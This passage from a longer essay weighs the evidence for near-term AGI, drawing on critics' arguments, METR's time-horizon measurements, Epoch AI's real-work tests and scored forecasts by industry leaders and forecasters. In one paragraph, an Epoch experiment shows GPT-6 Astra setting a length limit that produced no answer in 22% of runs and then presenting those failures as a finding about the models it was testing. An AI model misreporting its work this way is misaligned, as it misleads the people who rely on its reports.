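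If lab researchers are the people closest to AGI, MacKenzie's model predicts that they will be less sure of it than the investors and customers who rely on their work. The interviews could not properly test this, because they included no investors, executives at companies that buy AI, or government officials. Lab researchers were more convinced than academics, but academics are not users of the labs' products in MacKenzie's sense. Many have built careers on other approaches, which puts them closer to the supporters of rival weapons, whom the model also predicts will be doubtful.

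The trough also concerns certainty rather than optimism. A lab researcher who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 is less certain than an academic who gives it 2%. One lab researcher said it was impossible to picture the world after an AI had rapidly improved itself, and compared the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that nobody can see past. That researcher expected an enormous change but was very unsure what it would be like.

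It is also unclear who is closest to the relevant knowledge. Lab researchers build the models, but several of those interviewed based their expectations on METR's measurements of time horizons. One planned to "just assume something like that is roughly true". In these cases, lab researchers are using evidence that METR's staff produced. METR's staff also gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, as MacKenzie's model would predict, although that survey question was about their jobs, not AGI.

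## Whether the belief goes further than the evidence

Lab researchers who base their expectations on METR's measurements are relying on something outsiders can examine. Critics of the AI companies think most belief in AGI has no such support. Their case, put together from several writers, has three steps:

1. Engineers believe in AGI because companies that profit from the belief promote it.
2. Those companies would call AGI near whether or not it was.
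3. The belief is therefore no reason to expect AGI.

### The critics

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven attacked the belief in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2025. He called a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality" (Heaven, 2025). The comparison with a conspiracy theory fits someone who predicts every year that AGI is three years away and treats each missed date as a short delay. It doesn't fit Ryan Greenblatt well, because he published a probability and lowered it when progress in 2025 disappointed him.

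Heaven also quotes Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh. Vallor points out that people promoted computers and the internet as the future too, but those exist and "AGI doesn't exist". This difference means that all the evidence for AGI has to be indirect. But every invention, whether or not it eventually worked, was once in the same position.

The AI Now Institute focuses more on how the belief helps the companies. It argues that talk of AGI gives their plans "a veneer of inevitability", because if one company doesn't build it, another supposedly will. It compares the present boom with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the American government spent a billion dollars on general advances in AI and got little of what it hoped for. That programme also depended on scaling up computing power and data. The parallel is a fair reason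 for doubt, although the programme's planners had nothing like OpenAI's 2020 finding that language models improve predictably with scale.

The institute also cites scholars, including the linguist Emily Bender, who say that AI can't create anything and can only "reflect, compress, even remix" what people have made. The AI-written proofs of October 2026 count against this, because nobody had proved those theorems before. The proofs may remix known techniques, but so do many proofs by people.

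Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, writing for Tech Policy Press, argue that definitions of AGI mostly serve the economic interests of the organisations trying to build it, or the mystique of people with fringe ideologies. OpenAI's changing definitions support this argument. It is a good reason to discount any company's declaration that AGI has arrived, but it applies less to a forecast that uses a definition from outside the companies, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's.

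### Motives and evidence

The first step of the critics' case is only partly true. Belief in AGI is older than the companies, and most programmers who changed their minds in late 2025 did so after using a product. Even if every believer had got the idea from a company, that would not make the idea false. Learning that a reason for a belief is worthless removes that reason but doesn't supply one for the opposite view. If a company that sells umbrellas forecasts rain, a sensible listener ignores the forecast and goes back to whatever they thought before, which may have been that rain was likely.

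In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", as quoted in The Irish Times' *AI is already a focus of endless delusion, magical thinking* (2025). The statement includes no date and no test, so no outcome could contradict it. The columnist thought it made sense for people in Altman's position to talk AGI up.

A more definite prediction might still be very weak evidence. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a chief executive would predict AGI within five years if it is that near, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.19, so an engineer who thought AGI within five years was 20% likely should raise that to about 23% on hearing the prediction. The critics' conclusion that such statements give no reason at all to expect AGI would be slightly too strong, but close enough for most purposes.

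Results differ from announcements because a lab with weak models could still say AGI is near, but it could not publish hundreds of correct proofs of open problems. Companies also sometimes publish unflattering findings. Google reported in October 2026 that AI had not noticeably sped up its research as a whole, and OpenAI published figures showing that its models did much worse on its own staff's work than outsiders had estimated.

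The critics can reply that companies choose which tests to publicise and what outside evaluators may reveal. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR saw confidential evidence inside the company and could share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this material could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

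Readers therefore have an independent organisation's judgement of evidence they can't see, which is stronger support than Anthropic's word but weaker than a result they could check themselves. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another careful evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

### METR's time horizons

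METR's best-known measurements are of public models, so a company can't hide them in the same way. They have also shaped belief in AGI, though they don't come from an AI lab. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who called METR's work "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's main graph, often to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work.

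*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long each task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

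METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each task near its horizon.

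The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, measured on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the older pace, the horizon would have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to only about seven hours by November 2026.

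The exact lengths are much less certain than the direction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the update before this one, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62.

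Each doubling may not be an equally large step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check how well the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth before 2025 was therefore easier than it looked, but the growth from one hour to 27 hours started above that easier range.

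### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested AI on work its staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standard it would apply to an employee's work. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models had met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of AI ability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

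*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in October, when the best models met an average of 65% of the requirements on a marking scheme. A task counts as automated only at 100%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employer would have sent the work back because of this mistake, even if the rest was good.

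METR and Epoch AI can both be right, partly because they set different standards. METR's main figure is based on a 50% success rate, while Epoch AI wants work it could use without corrections. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 in about 36% of attempts.

METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer, while Epoch AI's tasks depend on context and taste. METR has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program scores it. The people METR times are also new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so they take longer than an experienced employee would.

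METR's November report included some less tidy tasks, and the results were much closer to Epoch AI's. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains some of the difference, since it works best where a computer can check the answer.

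Epoch AI's finding that AI succeeded at none of the tasks is less absolute than it sounds. Before the October round, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making. If the group removes each task that AI masters, it will keep finding that AI fails all the remaining ones until none are left.

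The same article shows how quickly evidence of failure can go out of date. In November, one reader supported its findings by citing the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects. The reader gave the best agent's success rate as 2.5%, which was the figure from October 2025. The day after the comment, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

### What the measurements show about AGI

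Epoch AI's results are good evidence that AGI had not arrived by November 2026, at least under a definition that covers most office jobs. They are weaker evidence about when it will arrive, because they show what AI can do now but not how fast it is improving. METR's trend shows the rate of improvement, but only on checkable software tasks. To get a date for AGI from it, an engineer has to assume either that this progress carries over to jobs that depend on judgement, or that AI good enough at software will speed up the research needed for everything else.

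Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between tests and real work. Naam used Epoch AI's index to estimate the horizons METR would find for models that OpenAI and Google use internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio for OpenAI held generally, a model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks could be trusted with about 18 minutes of an OpenAI researcher's work.

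The size of this gap is doubtful because it comes from comparing an estimate with two companies' internal records. Naam's critics objected that the index might be a poor basis for the estimate, that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even a gap a quarter as large would be a serious problem for anyone who uses the METR graph to predict when AI will replace office workers.

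In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that a higher score usually means a better model, but that nobody can tell from the score how much better. A small gain on a test might reflect a huge gain in real ability or hardly any. If Lewis is right, claims that AI is "halfway" to AGI or that progress has slowed have no clear meaning.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

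One way to test whether believers expect too much is to score their past predictions. Epoch AI did this for 421 people who had forecast AI's progress in 2025 for a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI. They were unusually strong believers, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Of the 421, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less.

| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
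|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

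On the five tests of ability, these enthusiasts' forecasts were about right or a little too cautious, except about software faults. Their revenue forecasts were much too cautious, as revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year. The revenue suggests that many customers found the existing products useful, since customers don't pay for AGI that might exist later. The forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry.

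This record does not show that their dates for AGI are right. People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the year's results about equally well. Some of them may also have agreed about the tests but disagreed about what the tests mean. Epoch AI gives this explanation for much of the difference between Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who thought it was decades away. Both could accept every row of the table and keep their timelines.

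Company leaders have made bolder predictions, and several have already come due:

- **Elon Musk** guessed in an interview on X in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. It was not. The best model METR had measured by then succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person five hours.
- **Sam Altman** wrote in his January 2025 essay *Reflections* that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. In METR's experiment that year, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Agents that could finish substantial projects came only at the end of the year, so Altman was early by roughly a year.
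- **Dario Amodei** told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In October 2026 the share at Google was above 75%, and people still had to guide or contribute to most changes.

Amodei's best-known prediction is harder to judge. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI, which he described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. By early December 2026, AI had solved famous problems in mathematics but still could not plan a research project to Epoch AI's standard. Because Amodei gave 2026 as the earliest plausible date, a later arrival wouldn't prove him wrong.

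All three men expected too much too soon, but people remember leaders' boldest statements best, so these predictions are probably less accurate than their average. Altman and Amodei also seem to have been about a year or two early on trends that were real. An engineer who had added two years to each of their dates would have predicted progress better than one who ignored them.

### Forecasters in 2026

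Several close observers of AI thought during 2026 that they had been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) a month after publishing her forecasts for the year. She already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. The old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, she now predicted more than 100 hours.

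METR's figure of 27 hours in November was above the old trend and far below Cotra's correction. At a doubling every 3.6 months, public models would reach 100 hours around mid-2027. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.

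The AI Futures Project, which includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, changed its forecasts the most. In 2025 it had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecasts closer to 2027 again after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

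That is a big change to base on one report. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI's share of the acceleration were the same, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that might narrow the range. Lifland and colleagues may turn out to be right, but readers who adopt their date are trusting the forecasters, who relied on METR, which relied on Anthropic.

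Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests and overestimate what it would soon do in the world. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, similarly says that models get more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the main exception. The evidence therefore supports belief in rapid progress, but not confidence that AI will replace most office workers within a year or two.

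### Disagreements that more data would not settle

Some believers and doubters would still disagree if they had all of Anthropic's redacted evidence. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls the two camps "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think technology is bound to transform humanity, while weaker ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think this is probable. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower change. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully make such forecasts. Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions that they think science can't answer.

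The first question is whether a machine can be intelligent at all, and how anyone would know. The philosopher John Searle argued that something about biology may be essential to intelligence. He thought a machine could give the right answers without understanding them, so better test scores would not have changed his mind. But engineers who want to know whether AI will be able to do their jobs don't need to settle this question. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI mentions only performance and cost.

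People also disagree about how far ahead it makes sense to predict. Kurzweil draws a single trend from the Big Bang to the 2040s, while the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years. A scorecard for 2025 covers only one year, so it is little help in settling this. Researchers could learn more by scoring forecasts made decades in advance, though they would still have to decide whether AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for the results to apply.

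The third question is whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. Kurzweil expects each new technology to take over as the last one reaches its limits, so progress overall keeps accelerating. His critic Theodore Modis thinks all such growth eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve. Modis is probably right that limits exist, but it is hard to tell where they are. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. Fisher and Severini report that it is now about 92% in the United States and still rising.

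METR faces the same difficulty with time horizons. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, and tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will flatten. More data will eventually show whether the curve bends, but engineers who have to choose a career or a research topic in 2026 can't wait for it.

Economists have some evidence that progress gets harder. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the world needs ever more researchers to keep up the same pace. AI could reverse this by doing much of the research. If it doubled the world's research effort, it would make up for about 13 years of the decline. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether it could keep doubling that effort.

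Fisher and Severini go too far when they argue that anyone who expects AGI soon must believe that technology will keep growing exponentially. AGI is a threshold, and steady progress can also reach it. An engineer could expect AI to improve by the same amount each year, think that five more years of this would be enough, and doubt every prediction of explosive growth afterwards. Their objection is much stronger against people who call AGI inevitable, since that claim requires certainty where the evidence supports only probabilities.
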